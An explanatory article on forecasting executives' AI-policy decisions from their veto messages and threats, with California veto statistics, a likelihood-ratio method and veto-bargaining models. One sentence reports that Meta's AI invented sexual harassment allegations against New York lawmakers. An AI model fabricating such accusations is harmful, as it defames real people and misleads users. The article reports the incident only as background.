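# How well official justifications predict the next moves of AI policymakers

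## What executives say when they sign or reject a bill

In the United States, a bill that passes a legislature goes to the president or, in a state, to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Executives often explain their decision in writing, and people with a stake in the subject read the explanation for hints about the next decision. These hints are especially useful to forecasters of AI regulation, because legislators can return a year later with a new version of a vetoed bill.

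In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required operators of generative AI systems (software that produces text, images or sound on request) to warn users that the output might be inaccurate. Hochul wrote that she supports "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but that this bill covered every generative system "regardless of context", including art and fiction, and so might conflict with federal protections for speech (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta, among others, had lobbied against the bill and had also warned of constitutional problems. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Its two sponsors had a personal interest in it, because in 2024 Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against a number of state lawmakers, including both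 of them.

If the sponsors return with a bill that exempts novels, films and satire, Hochul will probably sign it if we take her at her word. Someone who paid more attention to the lobbying might expect another veto on new grounds. Choosing between these predictions requires knowing how well a stated rationale (the reason an executive gives in public) predicts later conduct, compared with a revealed incentive (a political or material pressure that an observer infers from known facts and past choices).

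### From passage to signature or veto

The federal procedure is the model for most of the others. Once a bill reaches the White House, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. A president who objects returns the bill with a message to the chamber where it began (Congressional Research Service, *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes*, 2019). That chamber enters the message in its journal and may vote again. If two-thirds of the members present and voting in each chamber back the bill, it becomes law anyway, which is called an override. If the president takes no action, the bill becomes law unsigned, unless Congress has adjourned and cannot receive it back. In that case the bill fails, which is called a pocket veto, and Congress can respond only by passing a new bill.

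Pocket vetoes are difficult for forecasters who rely on official explanations, because the president does not have to send Congress formal objections. They made up 1,066 of the 2,576 vetoes between 1789 and July 2019. Congress overrode 111 of the 1,510 regular vetoes in that period, about 7 percent. From 1961 to July 2019, when vetoes of minor bills for the benefit of named individuals were much rarer, it overrode 38 of 245 (15.5 percent). A veto therefore usually settles the fate of the text in hand, and the contest moves to a successor bill, meaning a later bill with the same aim, whether or not the text has changed.

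All 50 governors can veto whole bills, according to the National Governors Association's *Powers and Authority*. In a large majority of states, an unsigned bill becomes law after a set number of days; in the rest, it dies. Some governors can strike out single items, and a few can revise the bill itself through an amendatory veto. Under the California Constitution, the governor has 12 days to act on most bills and about a month for those that accumulate at the end of a session, and an override requires the votes of two-thirds of all members of each house. The Legislature has 60 days to take up a veto, which stands if it does nothing, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Governor's Actions on Bills* by the lobbyist and columnist Micheli (2023).

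New York also requires two-thirds of the elected members to override a veto, according to the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* (2014). On paper, then, the legislature that passed the AI warning bill almost unanimously had the votes to enact it over Hochul's objection. Hochul also has a say over timing. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reported that she called up 61 passed bills and had signed 40 and vetoed 21 about two weeks later.

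### The documents and the people who draft them

A veto threat is a public warning, made before a bill is final, that the executive will or may reject it. In Washington it usually appears in a Statement of Administration Policy, the White House's formal written position on a bill before Congress. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget agency, drafts the statement, circulates it to other agencies and sends the cleared version to Congress. Vought (2025), the OMB director, set out these steps for agency heads in the memo *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* and warned them to expect hard deadlines, because a statement must arrive before the vote.

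The Congressional Research Service's *Statements of Administration Policy* (2016) describes two strengths of veto threat. The stronger says the president will veto the bill, and the weaker says senior advisors would recommend a veto. The White House chooses between them deliberately. OMB officials told the political scientist Samuel Kernell (2005) that neither kind goes out without explicit White House approval, and he found archived drafts with blanks where the president's staff could fill in who was making the threat and how strongly. The officials also told him that plain "opposition" without veto language served as a veto watch, something short of a warning.

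No statute governs these statements, and a president may lawfully sign a bill after threatening to veto it. Presidents have a reason to follow through because backing down leads legislators to discount the next threat. The same Congressional Research Service report notes that a firm threat leaves less room to negotiate afterwards, which is presumably why the advisors' version exists.

A veto message is the written explanation an executive sends the legislature with a rejected bill. Unlike a veto threat, it has a basis in the U.S. and California constitutions, which both provide for returning a vetoed bill with objections. Neither constitution requires the executive to hold to those objections when considering a later bill.

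Executives sign these messages, but much of the content comes from staff. A federal agency that recommends a veto must submit a draft of the message, and its advice to the president is privileged. In California, the governor generally receives at least three confidential reports on each bill (Micheli 2019, *Enrolled Bill Reports and Gubernatorial Action*): one from the Department of Finance, one from the agency that would carry out the law, and one from the Legislature's lawyers on conflicts with other bills. Letters from interest groups go into the same file. The Department of Finance usually opposes any bill whose cost the budget does not already cover. When a veto message cites cost, the objection may therefore come from a standing rule, in which case it will also apply to the next bill.

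Some messages contain something close to a forecast. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 76 in October 2025, which would have given the state's motor vehicle department new duties, he cited a deficit in the fund that pays for the department. In the message, which the California State Senate reproduces, he wrote that postponing the start date "does not solve the underlying fiscal challenges" and that he wanted a very high bar for new spending until the deficit was dealt with. A reader can predict from this that a successor bill with a later start date will fail, and that one that reaches him after the fund has recovered will have a better chance. Hochul's reference to "constitutional and pragmatic challenges" is much harder to turn into a testable prediction.

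A signing statement is a written comment that an executive issues when signing a bill. Governors often call theirs signing messages. No constitutional provision calls for them. In the Justice Department's *The Legal Significance of Presidential Signing Statements* (1993), Assistant Attorney General Walter Dellinger wrote that presidents use them to explain a law's likely effects to the public, to direct officials how to carry it out, and to announce that they consider a provision unconstitutional and will not enforce it. He added in a footnote that presidents use them to tell Congress how they will respond to future legislation.

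Dellinger held that a president's reading of a statute in a signing statement binds other executive branch officials, because they work for the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Signing Statements* finds little support for the idea that signing statements have legal effect in themselves. The two positions are compatible, because an instruction can bind subordinates without changing the law. California's courts have gone further in one respect, relying on governors' messages as evidence of what a statute means. Capitol Weekly's *The use of bill signing messages by California governors* counts more than two dozen appellate decisions that do so.

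### What counts as a next move

A prediction about a governor's next move can be scored only if the move is an event that people with opposite politics would agree had or had not happened by a given date.

The most obvious move to forecast is whether the governor will sign or veto a successor bill. The forecaster should settle in advance what counts as a successor, since a sponsor may bring back half of the old bill inside a different one. The forecast is also conditional on a successor reaching the governor's desk, which may never happen. The chance of that is separate from the chance that the governor then signs it.

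An executive can also act without the legislature. In September 2026, Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed tougher rules (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In between, he signed a narrower AI safety law. A forecaster who asked only whether he would sign the next bill would have made no forecast about the order.

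After an executive signs a bill, the next thing to predict is whether the agency will enforce it by writing the rules, filling the posts and bringing cases. Enforcement is the hardest outcome to check because inaction has no date, so a workable forecasting question names one concrete step and a deadline.

An executive may also ask for amendments or delay. In *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages*, Micheli (2025) lists 24 bills from that year that Newsom signed with a message attached, including a frontier AI law, and notes that such messages sometimes request follow-up legislation. The messages aren't binding, but in his experience agencies and the Legislature generally follow them. In a 2022 message on a tax bill, Newsom asked lawmakers to run future measures with a significant fiscal impact through the annual budget process. Forecasters could infer from this that such tax bills would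 meet resistance outside that process.

### Three accounts of a stated reason

Executives may simply mean what they write in veto messages. If so, a governor will sign a successor bill that fixes the stated defect and veto one that doesn't, whoever is lobbying. The governor should also raise the same objection to other bills with the same flaw, including bills that the governor's allies want. A second veto on a new ground would count against sincerity, but not decisively, because a message need only list enough objections to justify one veto. Hochul, for example, may have objections she didn't need to mention.

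The message may instead be a bargaining signal meant to get a better bill from the legislature. Kernell points out that legislators do not take a president's threats at face value, since the president may be bluffing. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they have no direct consequences for the sender and bind nobody, though they may still carry information. Legislators therefore also weigh public support for the bill, the president's record on the question and on past threats, and above all whether the bill would leave the president better off than no bill. If this account is right, the objection shows which way the executive wants the text to move but not how far it must go. An executive who demands five changes may settle for two, and the executive's staff would probably help draft the next bill. Political scientists have modeled and tested this kind of bargaining in detail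 for presidents.

Counting broken and kept threats will not settle which account is true. George W. Bush's White House issued 32 written veto threats during the Congress of 2003–2004, by Kernell's count, and Bush vetoed no bills. The totals would be the same whether Congress, which his own party controlled, changed the bills to suit him or some of the threats were empty, and either may have happened.

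On the cynical account, the stated reason is public cover for another motive. CalMatters (2025), a California news organization, writes that Newsom typically calls a vetoed bill bad policy, redundant or too expensive, but that he also blocks bills because they are controversial or because powerful interests oppose them. If the stated reason is cover, amending a bill to address it achieves little, because the governor will find new objections while the pressure lasts and drop the old one without explanation when it lifts. A forecaster would then do better to watch donors, lobbyists and election dates and mostly ignore the stated reasons.

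Hochul's constitutional worry matches the one that the tech trade groups raised, but the match is weak evidence that their opposition drives her decisions. Lawyers for the industry and for a governor would both object to a bill with a real constitutional defect. Her response to a successor bill would be better evidence of whether the defect or the opposition matters to her if the bill fixed the defect while the industry still objected, or kept the defect after the industry dropped its opposition. If the defect and the opposition disappear together, both explanations predict that she will sign, so her signature would not help distinguish them.

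### Turning a reason into a number

Dinner invitations can illustrate the short calculation for weighing a reason. Suppose 100 people declined a host's first invitation and 25 of them accepted a second. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in comparable past cases, is 25 percent. Odds express this as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, which here is 25 to 75, or 1 to 3.

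Some of these people had explained that they had another engagement that evening. Of the 25 who later came, 15 had given this excuse, which is 60 percent. Of the 75 who stayed away again, 15 had given it, which is 20 percent. The excuse is three times as common among people who will come as among people who will not, and this figure of 3 is its likelihood ratio. To update the forecast for someone who gave the excuse, the host multiplies:

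new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/3 × 3 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 are a 50 percent chance, which matches the count, since 15 of the 30 people who gave the excuse came.

The excuse was useful evidence, whether or not it was true, because people who would stay away gave it less often than people who would come. Many of those who gave it may have been lying. If 45 of the 75 who would stay away had given it, the same 60 percent rate as those who would come, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the host's estimate would have stayed at 25 percent, however sincere the excuse sounded.

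The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25, while a 25 percent forecast scores about 0.56 if the guest comes and 0.06 if not. A host who gives everyone on the list a 25 percent chance averages 0.188. Giving 50 percent to the 30 people with the excuse and 14 percent to the other 70 lowers the average to 0.161, a real but modest improvement for evidence that tripled the odds.

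The same formula applies to a governor's veto message. Finding the two percentages is difficult because it requires a collection of past vetoes with recorded reasons and successor bills that reached the governor's desk.

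## Base rates and the kinds of reason given

California is the easiest place to start such a collection. Its legislature sends the governor about a thousand bills in most years, the governor has to state his objections to each one he vetoes, and Micheli's *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (2025) gives the totals used below for 2019 to 2025. For 2026, the Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026) gives 1,040 approvals and 120 vetoes. The newspaper attributes these numbers to Newsom's whole term, but they must be for 2026 alone, because they add up to the 1,160 bills that lawmakers sent him that year according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto?* (2026).

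| Year | Bills reaching Newsom | Vetoed | Share vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |
| 2026 | 1,160 | 120 | 10.3% |
| All years | 7,801 | 1,051 | 13.5% |

Newsom vetoed between one in eight and one in seven of the bills he received, while Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed 26.5 percent over seven years. Micheli's *How Many Bills Historically Get to the Governor's Desk?* (2025) reports an average of 17.4 percent for California governors over 42 years, with a low of just over 1 percent under Jerry Brown and a high of 35 percent under Schwarzenegger.

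A small error in the year's veto rate barely worsens a forecaster's score. Someone who gave every bill of 2026 a 14 percent chance of a veto, Newsom's average until then, would have had an average Brier score of 0.094. Knowing that the year's rate would be 10.3 percent would have improved the score only to 0.093. To do noticeably better, a forecaster has to judge which bills are more likely to be vetoed.

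Timing helps a little in predicting vetoes. CalMatters calculated in 2024 that Newsom vetoed about 18 percent of the bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned at the end of August, compared with about 16 percent for the whole year. His veto rate on earlier bills must therefore have been much lower, presumably because contested bills take longest to pass.

The size of the legislative vote helps predict vetoes less than one would expect. LAist's *Legislators could override nearly every Newsom veto. Why don't they?* reports that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both chambers by more than two-thirds. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in each chamber that year, so bills normally passed by wide margins.

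The veto rate also understates how often the governor gets his way. According to LAist's *Gavin Newsom cited 3 main reasons in his vetoes this year*, the Senate Appropriations Committee kills hundreds of bills a year in secret, often at the request of the governor's administration. These bills never reach his desk, so he never has to explain why he opposed them.

### Bills introduced and bills passed

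In June 2026, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, published veto rates for the 2025–2026 sessions that look nothing like Micheli's. Colorado came first with 7.98 percent, followed by California with 3.31, Wisconsin with 2.95 and New York with 1.22. The gap arises because MultiState divides vetoes by the number of bills introduced, while Micheli divides them by the number that reach the governor. One rate can be worked out from the other:

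vetoes ÷ bills introduced = (bills passed ÷ bills introduced) × (vetoes ÷ bills passed)

In 2024, California legislators introduced 2,159 bills and passed 1,206 of them, or 55.9 percent. Governor Newsom vetoed 15.7 percent of the bills passed, or 8.8 percent of those introduced. Across all the states, by MultiState's count, legislatures passed 9.7 percent of some 191,600 bills, and governors vetoed 4.4 percent of the bills they received, or 0.4 percent of those introduced.

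A rate on MultiState's measure may be low because the governor signs nearly everything or because the legislature introduces many bills and passes few. New York's 1.22 percent is therefore a poor guide to what Hochul will do with a bill on her desk. She vetoed 21 of the 61 bills in the batch mentioned earlier, about a third, though one batch may not be typical of a year.

California's veto rate of 3.31 percent is also out of date, because MultiState published it before Newsom's September decisions. If that rate rests almost entirely on his 123 vetoes in 2025, legislators had introduced about 3,700 bills. Adding the 120 vetoes from 2026 would raise the rate to about 6.5 percent, not far below Colorado's.

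Someone forecasting the fate of a newly introduced bill needs both the chance that it passes and the share of passed bills that the governor vetoes, and the first usually matters more. For a bill already on the governor's desk, only the second is relevant. Legislators may still override a veto, and in Kentucky they need only a simple majority to do so. Republican legislators there have overridden almost every veto by the Democratic governor, Andy Beshear, while California's legislature last overrode a veto in 1979. Beshear's reasons therefore matter much less to a forecaster than Newsom's do.

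An average over all passed bills still mixes trivial bills with important ones. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* illustrates this with two vetoes by Harry Truman in June 1947. One stopped a payment to the guardian of one child, and the other was against the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labor law, yet each counts as one veto. Presidents vetoed about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed from 1945 to 1992, but as many as 20 percent of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. A bill to regulate the largest AI companies is more like Taft-Hartley than the child's payment, so a forecaster who starts from the average for all bills will probably start too low.

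### When a vetoed bill returns

In Congress, a veto generally kills a minor bill for good. Cameron found that presidents and legislators bargain over successive versions of a bill mostly when the legislation is among the most consequential. He suggests that scarce floor time explains this, since another vote on a vetoed bill takes time from other business.

California's legislators are much more willing to reintroduce vetoed bills. CalMatters searched the more than 2,000 bills introduced in 2025 and found at least 80 that resembled, and in some cases copied, bills that Newsom or an earlier governor had vetoed. Its reporters relied on the legislature's bill analyses, which often mention previous vetoes. This method missed bills whose analyses left out the earlier veto, so CalMatters' *Zombie bills* treats 80 as a likely underestimate. Labor groups backed about a quarter of the returning bills,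 and business groups almost as many.

In 2025, Newsom vetoed six bills that he had vetoed before. One would have made it easier for farmworkers to claim compensation for heat illness, and another would have let community colleges offer nursing degrees. He called both "nearly identical" to the earlier versions and gave the same reasons. The other four dealt with county behavioral health teams, insurance coverage for menopause treatment, reparations, and a study of women veterans' mental health. By mid-2025, he had also vetoed "substantially similar" bills on diversity audits of the governor's appointees six times in a row.

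Other sponsors changed their text and succeeded. Newsom had vetoed a bill by Assemblymember Ash Kalra to stop foreign labor contractors from exploiting workers. Kalra narrowed it to farmworkers to meet the governor's concerns, and Newsom signed it in 2025, seven years after the effort began. This is consistent with Newsom having meant his objection, but he would also have signed if he had been bargaining for a smaller bill.

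None of this gives a base rate for successor bills, because nobody has published how many of the returning bills reached Newsom or how many of those he signed. If ten reached him in 2025, his six vetoes amount to 60 percent, and a sponsor should expect another veto. If 37 did, he vetoed 16 percent, which is close to his rate for all bills that year. The figure of 37 is a rough guess, based on the fact that fewer than 46 percent of the bills introduced in 2025 reached him that year, and 46 percent of 80 returning bills is about 37. Returning bills may do better than others in the legislature, since most of their supporters have already voted for them once. They may also do worse, if committee chairs who know the governor's view stop them sooner.

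A researcher could collect the real figure from public records by starting with the vetoes. Starting with the bills that return would miss all the sponsors who gave up. For the 189 vetoes of 2024, the steps would be these:

1. Read each veto message and record the reason before looking up what happened next. The California State Senate prints the messages on its own bills in full, so at least half of the work needs no special access.
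2. Search the 2025 and 2026 sessions for successors by author, by the sections of law they would change, and by the mentions of earlier vetoes that CalMatters used.
3. Have someone who does not know the outcome judge whether each successor fixed the stated defect.
4. Look up whether it reached the governor and what he did. The governor's office publishes lists of his decisions, such as the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 10.13.25* (2025).

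The result would be the share of vetoed bills that got a second decision, and his signing rates for successors that fixed the stated defect and for those that did not. If the two rates were about equal, his stated reasons would be nearly worthless as evidence of what he would sign next.

The search should cover the state budget as well as successor bills. Newsom vetoed a bill by Assemblymember Tom Lackey to exempt wildfire victims' settlements from state tax, writing that such provisions belonged in the budget process. His next proposed budget included tax breaks for some disaster settlements.

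Newsom's 2026 vetoes will not help test whether his stated reasons predict his later decisions, because he leaves office in January 2027 and any successors to those 120 bills will go to a governor who didn't write the objections.

### Seven kinds of reason

In *Bases for Gubernatorial Vetoes and Governor Newsom's Themes?* (Fox and Hounds Daily, 2019), Micheli sorted Newsom's 172 vetoes of 2019 into 20 themes, as advice for legislators and lobbyists. Twenty themes are too many for calculating base rates, since some would contain only a few bills. Most of the themes fit into seven kinds of reason, each of which implies something definite about a successor bill.

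| Stated reason | What the governor should do next if it is the real one | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Veto a successor with the same unfunded cost, and sign one that the budget pays for every year | A veto of a successor with permanent funding |
| Duplication | Veto the bill while an agency is already doing the work, and sign it if the agency stops | A veto after the agency has stopped |
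| "Premature" | Veto any version before the awaited event, and sign a compatible one afterwards | A new objection once the event has happened |
| Too broad or prescriptive | Sign a version that narrows the part he criticized | A veto of the narrowed version |
| Wrong level of government | Veto every state version, however modest, while local or federal officials can act | A signature on a state rule covering the same ground |
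| Legal doubt | Sign after a favorable court ruling, or after a redraft that removes the doubt | A veto after the court or the redraft has settled the matter |
| Rejection in principle | Veto every version that keeps the aim | A signature on a version that keeps it |

Published counts of these reasons depend heavily on who does the counting. For 2024, CalMatters put cost and policy problems at about 40 percent of vetoes each, counting a message under every reason Newsom gave. Micheli counted the same year's vetoes and got 30 percent for cost, 27 percent for policy, and 22 percent for bills that Newsom called unnecessary or a job for some other body. The choice of source also affects conclusions about trends. Micheli put cost at 41 percent for 2023, which suggests no change when compared with CalMatters' 2024 figure, but a drop of about a quarter when compared with Micheli's own.

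CalMatters' policy group is also too mixed to use for forecasting, because it combines bills that Newsom disagreed with and bills whose language he found too broad. A 2024 bill would have required warning labels on gas stoves, and Newsom called its fixed wording too "prescriptive" because the label could not keep up with new research. A successor that let a health agency update the label ought to satisfy him. In the same season he vetoed a bill to cap empty prison beds because he "fundamentally disagreed" with the approach. CalMatters lists the prison bill separately, under problems better fixed another way, but a tally of policy objections alone would not show which of the two bills was worth reintroducing.

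Forecasters have to read veto messages closely even when the reason given is cost, which is the most common reason and seems the easiest to test. State Senator Caroline Menjivar secured $5 million for her 2024 bill to provide condoms in public high schools, but Newsom vetoed it because "one-time funding does not adequately address the fiscal concerns". A forecaster who counted any bill with money in the budget as "funded" would have scored the veto as contradicting Newsom's stated reason, when he was applying the same reason more strictly. A fair test would need a successor bill with funding for every year.

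Newsom also repeats the cost objection across many bills. In 2025 he used the phrase "hostile economic policies", meaning those of the Trump administration, 28 times, in almost a quarter of his veto messages. The sentence containing it is identical in his vetoes of Senate Bill 274 and of a sales tax exemption for hydrogen fuel. A forecaster can learn little about any one bill from a sentence used so widely, but can test the objection across the group. If cost is the real obstacle, all these bills should keep failing while the deficit lasts and become more likely to pass when it ends. If one becomes law in a bad budget year, somebody probably wanted it more than the others.

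Duplication came next among the themes CalMatters identified in the 2025 veto messages, where its reporters found the word "duplicative" 16 times. That count must miss some cases, since Newsom can also write "redundant" or "not needed". A forecaster can check this objection on the day of the veto by finding out whether an agency is already doing the work. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill to license pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that negotiate drug prices between insurers and manufacturers, partly because he wanted more data first. Susan Bonilla, who heads the pharmacists' association that sponsored the bill, answered that a 2020 study had already been done and that the bill included its recommendations. When the facts behind an objection are this doubtful, meeting it is less likely to change the governor's mind.

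Objections about which level of government should act are harder to interpret. Newsom vetoed a requirement for speed warning devices in new cars, writing that federal regulators were already studying them and that California rules would create "a patchwork of regulations". Taken literally, this rules out any state law on the devices until the federal work ends. But he doesn't generally defer to Washington, since he promoted some of his 2026 laws as the opposite of Trump. A forecaster should assume the objection applies to that subject at that time and be slow to apply it to other bills.

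Legal doubt is most useful for forecasting when a court case is pending, because the forecast can be tied to the date of the ruling. Newsom vetoed a bill to let undocumented students work on campus and wrote that the courts should first address its legality. Without a case, it is hard to say when the doubt has been resolved, and lawyers may disagree about whether a redraft resolved it.

Sometimes the message includes a promise, which can be easier to score than any of the objections. In the pharmacy veto, Newsom said he was directing a state agency to propose a way of collecting the data the following year. Readers can check whether the agency produces its proposal by the end of the year without judging the governor's motives. Newsom also announced several initiatives of his own in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models.

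Micheli, a lobbyist, told CalMatters he estimates that political considerations decide only a small number of vetoes and signatures. He may be inclined to be polite about governors' offices because he has to deal with them, but he has also read more of these messages than almost anyone. His estimate is plausible for most of the thousand bills, which cover subjects like port emissions and leaflets about drowning. It is less reassuring about AI bills, because CalMatters says politics matters in the high-profile and contentious cases.

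### A worked example: SB 1220

In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1220, a bill to keep agencies from replacing their call center workers with AI or similar automated tools. He called the bill "premature" because it would set rules before the guidelines from his 2023 order came out. In that order, he directed the state to work out what part AI should play in its own offices.

Because this reason refers to an event, it predicts that Newsom will veto any version of the bill that reaches him before the guidelines appear, and that once they are out he will sign a version that agrees with them. He did not write that he supported a ban on replacing call center staff, and guidelines on how to use AI could easily permit what the bill would forbid. In that case, he could veto a later version even after the guidelines came out without contradicting himself.

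His record on automation suggests a less hopeful forecast. He had already twice vetoed bills against driverless trucks that the Teamsters union backed to protect jobs, and CalMatters describes him as friendly to large technology companies. Someone who gave more weight to that record would expect him to veto a call center bill even after the guidelines came out, citing a new objection. The two forecasts differ only for a later call center bill that follows the guidelines and fits them, so only such a bill could show which forecast is better.

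A bill vetoed in 2024 was unlikely to have a signed successor by the end of 2025. Even if all 80 returning bills of 2025 came from the vetoes of 2024, they would amount to 42 percent of those 189 vetoes. If they reached the governor at the same rate as other bills that year, which was under 46 percent, then at most about 19 percent of the vetoed bills got a second decision within a year. If he signed 84 percent of those, the rate implied by six vetoes among 37 bills, the chance of a signed successor would be about 16 percent. These numbers are rough, particularly because CalMatters' count is too low and also includes older vetoes. Still, they suggest that a forecaster should consider whether the bill will return at least as carefully as whether the governor was sincere. Calling a bill "premature" may make it less likely to return, since a sensible sponsor would wait for the guidelines.

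None of the six bills that Newsom vetoed for a second time in 2025 concerned call centers, so he probably did not veto a successor to the call-center bill on new grounds that year. Such a veto would have been the clearest evidence against his stated reason. Its absence does not confirm the reason, because the list is equally consistent with his signing a successor and with no successor reaching him.

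The period for a test ended on September 30, 2026, when Newsom finished acting on bills. If a forecaster had asked "Will Newsom sign a successor to SB 1220 before he leaves office?", the answer would be no unless he signed one, even if no successor ever reached him. A forecaster who had asked how he would act *if* a successor reached him should throw the question out if none did, because scoring it as a failure would count the legislature's actions against the stated reason.

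## What presidential veto threats show about stated objections

Veto threats test a stated objection faster than successor bills do, because most vetoed bills do not return within a year. A president objects while Congress can still change the text, and by the end of the session anyone can see what Congress changed and whether he signed. Political scientists have collected hundreds of these episodes and developed two competing explanations of why a threat would lead Congress to change a bill.

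Both explanations extend a bargaining game that Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. Congress makes a single offer, and the president either accepts it or keeps the existing law. If Congress knows exactly what he would accept, it sends him the most ambitious bill he is willing to sign, and he never vetoes anything. Cameron and McCarty (2004) therefore warn, in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, that a president who never uses the veto may still have forced Congress to rewrite its bills. Threats would be pointless in this game because Congress already knows the president's limits and he cannot bind himself to stricter ones. Each explanation drops one of these two conditions.

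### Threats that cost nothing

In Steven Matthews's 1989 coordination model, Congress does not know which bills the president would veto. A veto threat does not bind the president and carries no penalty, but Congress can still learn from it.

Suppose Congress wants to spend $100 million on a new program, which will get nothing without a bill. The president has a preferred amount and will sign a bill unless zero is closer to that amount than the bill's figure is. Congress thinks he is equally likely to be any of four kinds of president. The four kinds come from *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000), but the dollar amounts are only an illustration.

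| Kind of president | Prefers | Would sign up to | His message | Congress sends | He then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodator | $90m | $180m | No threat | $100m | Signs |
| Accommodator who bluffs | $55m | $110m | Threat | $60m | Signs |
| Compromiser | $30m | $60m | Threat | $60m | Signs |
| Recalcitrant | $0 | $0 | Threat | $60m | Vetoes |

If presidents could not send messages, Congress would ask for the full $100 million. Two of the four kinds of president would sign that bill, so Congress would get $50 million on average. Three of the four would sign a $60 million bill, for an average of $45 million. After a veto threat, Congress can rule out the plain accommodator. Of the three kinds left, only the bluffer would sign the $100 million bill, for an average of $33 million, while two would sign the $60 million bill, for an average of $40 million. Congress therefore cuts the program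 to $60 million.

The bluffer gets a better bill by threatening to veto one he would have signed. Congress can't safely ignore his threat, because the compromiser makes the same threat and would carry it out. The plain accommodator stays silent because he would rather have $100 million than $60 million. If he too preferred the smaller program, every president would threaten, and Congress would learn nothing.

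Matthews proved that the president's messages, however detailed, can lead Congress to propose at most two different bills. If Congress believed more precise statements, a president who was bluffing would repeat whatever a compromising president said. A threat therefore shows Congress, or a forecaster, which way the president wants a bill to change but not how far.

The model is hard to test because it always allows an outcome in which the president threatens at random and Congress ignores him. A researcher with enough freedom to invoke that outcome could explain any pattern of events. Cameron and colleagues therefore assumed that Congress and the president reach the outcome in which threats are informative whenever it is possible, and that presidents do not make threats that cannot work. Under these assumptions, the model rules out only threats that win no concession.

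### Pledges that are costly to break

In the rival commitment model, which Daniel Ingberman and Dennis Yao published in 1991, Congress knows exactly what the president wants. He announces which bills he will accept and faces a penalty if he later signs any other.

Suppose the bluffer from the table publicly pledges to veto anything above $60 million. Congress knows that his preferred amount is $55 million, so he would rather have $100 million, which is $45 million away, than nothing, which is $55 million away. But if breaking his word would hurt him more than that $10 million difference, he will veto the larger bill. Congress therefore sends him $60 million, even though it knows he prefers the larger bill to nothing.

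The penalty for breaking a pledge may be the same for any violation, as with a promise of no new taxes, or it may grow with the size of the violation. The president may do even better if Congress can override him. He pledges to sign only bills closer to his own position than the one that would just win two-thirds of Congress. Congress prefers the two-thirds bill to any he has promised to sign, so it passes that one. He vetoes it as promised and Congress overrides him, so he gets a law he prefers to the old one and keeps his reputation intact.

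Ingberman and Yao's model rules out much more than Matthews' does. A president never signs a bill that breaks his pledge, never vetoes one that satisfies it, and never makes a pledge that wins nothing. If he vetoes a bill after threatening to, Congress always overrides him. The models therefore differ most on bills in which Congress gives the president part of what he asked for. Matthews' model allows him to sign such a bill or to veto it without being overridden, while Ingberman and Yao's allows neither.

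### What followed 106 threats

To test the models, Cameron and colleagues started from the bills that Congress sent to presidents from 1945 to 1992, excluding minor bills and bills that Congress had passed again after a veto. Presidents signed 2,122 of the remaining 2,284 bills and vetoed 162. Cameron and colleagues studied all 162 vetoed bills and a random sample of 281 signed bills, and found that presidents had threatened to veto 106 of these 443 bills.

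The coders counted as a threat any statement by the president or certain officials that he would veto the bill, including harsh criticism that clearly implied a veto. Guesses by members of Congress did not count. The coders then listed the president's objections, compared them with the final text, and rated the concession as none, some or capitulation. Two people coded each bill separately, and a third settled disputes. The first two agreed 96 percent of the time on threats and 91 percent on concessions.

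| What Congress changed after the threat | Vetoed | Signed, in the sample | Signed, estimate for all bills | Estimated share signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Some of what he objected to | 36 | 27 | 171 | 83% |
| Everything he objected to | 0 | 10 | 85 | 100% |

Judging by the sample alone, presidents signed only 27 of the 63 partly accommodated bills, or 43 percent. That figure is far too low because the sample includes every veto but only a fraction of the signatures. The fraction also varies with the importance of the bill. It includes 91 of the 197 landmark bills that presidents signed, 94 of 262 important ones, and just 96 of 1,663 ordinary ones. Each sampled landmark law therefore stands for about 2.2 laws, each important one for 2.8, and each ordinary one for 17.3. The 27 signed bills consisted of 10 landmark, 10 important and 7 ordinary ones:

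10 × 2.2 + 10 × 2.8 + 7 × 17.3 ≈ 171

Adding the 36 vetoes to the 171 signed bills gives 207, so presidents signed an estimated 83 percent. The weights in the paper's appendix give the same share. By this estimate, presidents signed about 59 percent of partly accommodated landmark bills, 74 percent of important ones and 92 percent of ordinary ones. The overall figure depends heavily on seven ordinary laws in the sample, but it would still have been 77 percent if the sample had included only four.

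The sampling also affects how much to trust the two zeros in the table. The first is for bills that presidents vetoed after Congress had met all their objections. The researchers examined every veto, so they could have missed such a case only by miscoding it. The second zero, for bills that presidents signed although Congress had conceded nothing, is much less certain. If presidents had signed ten ordinary bills this way, a sample of 96 out of 1,663 would have had a 55 percent chance of missing all ten. With fifty such bills, the chance of missing them all would still have been about 5 percent.

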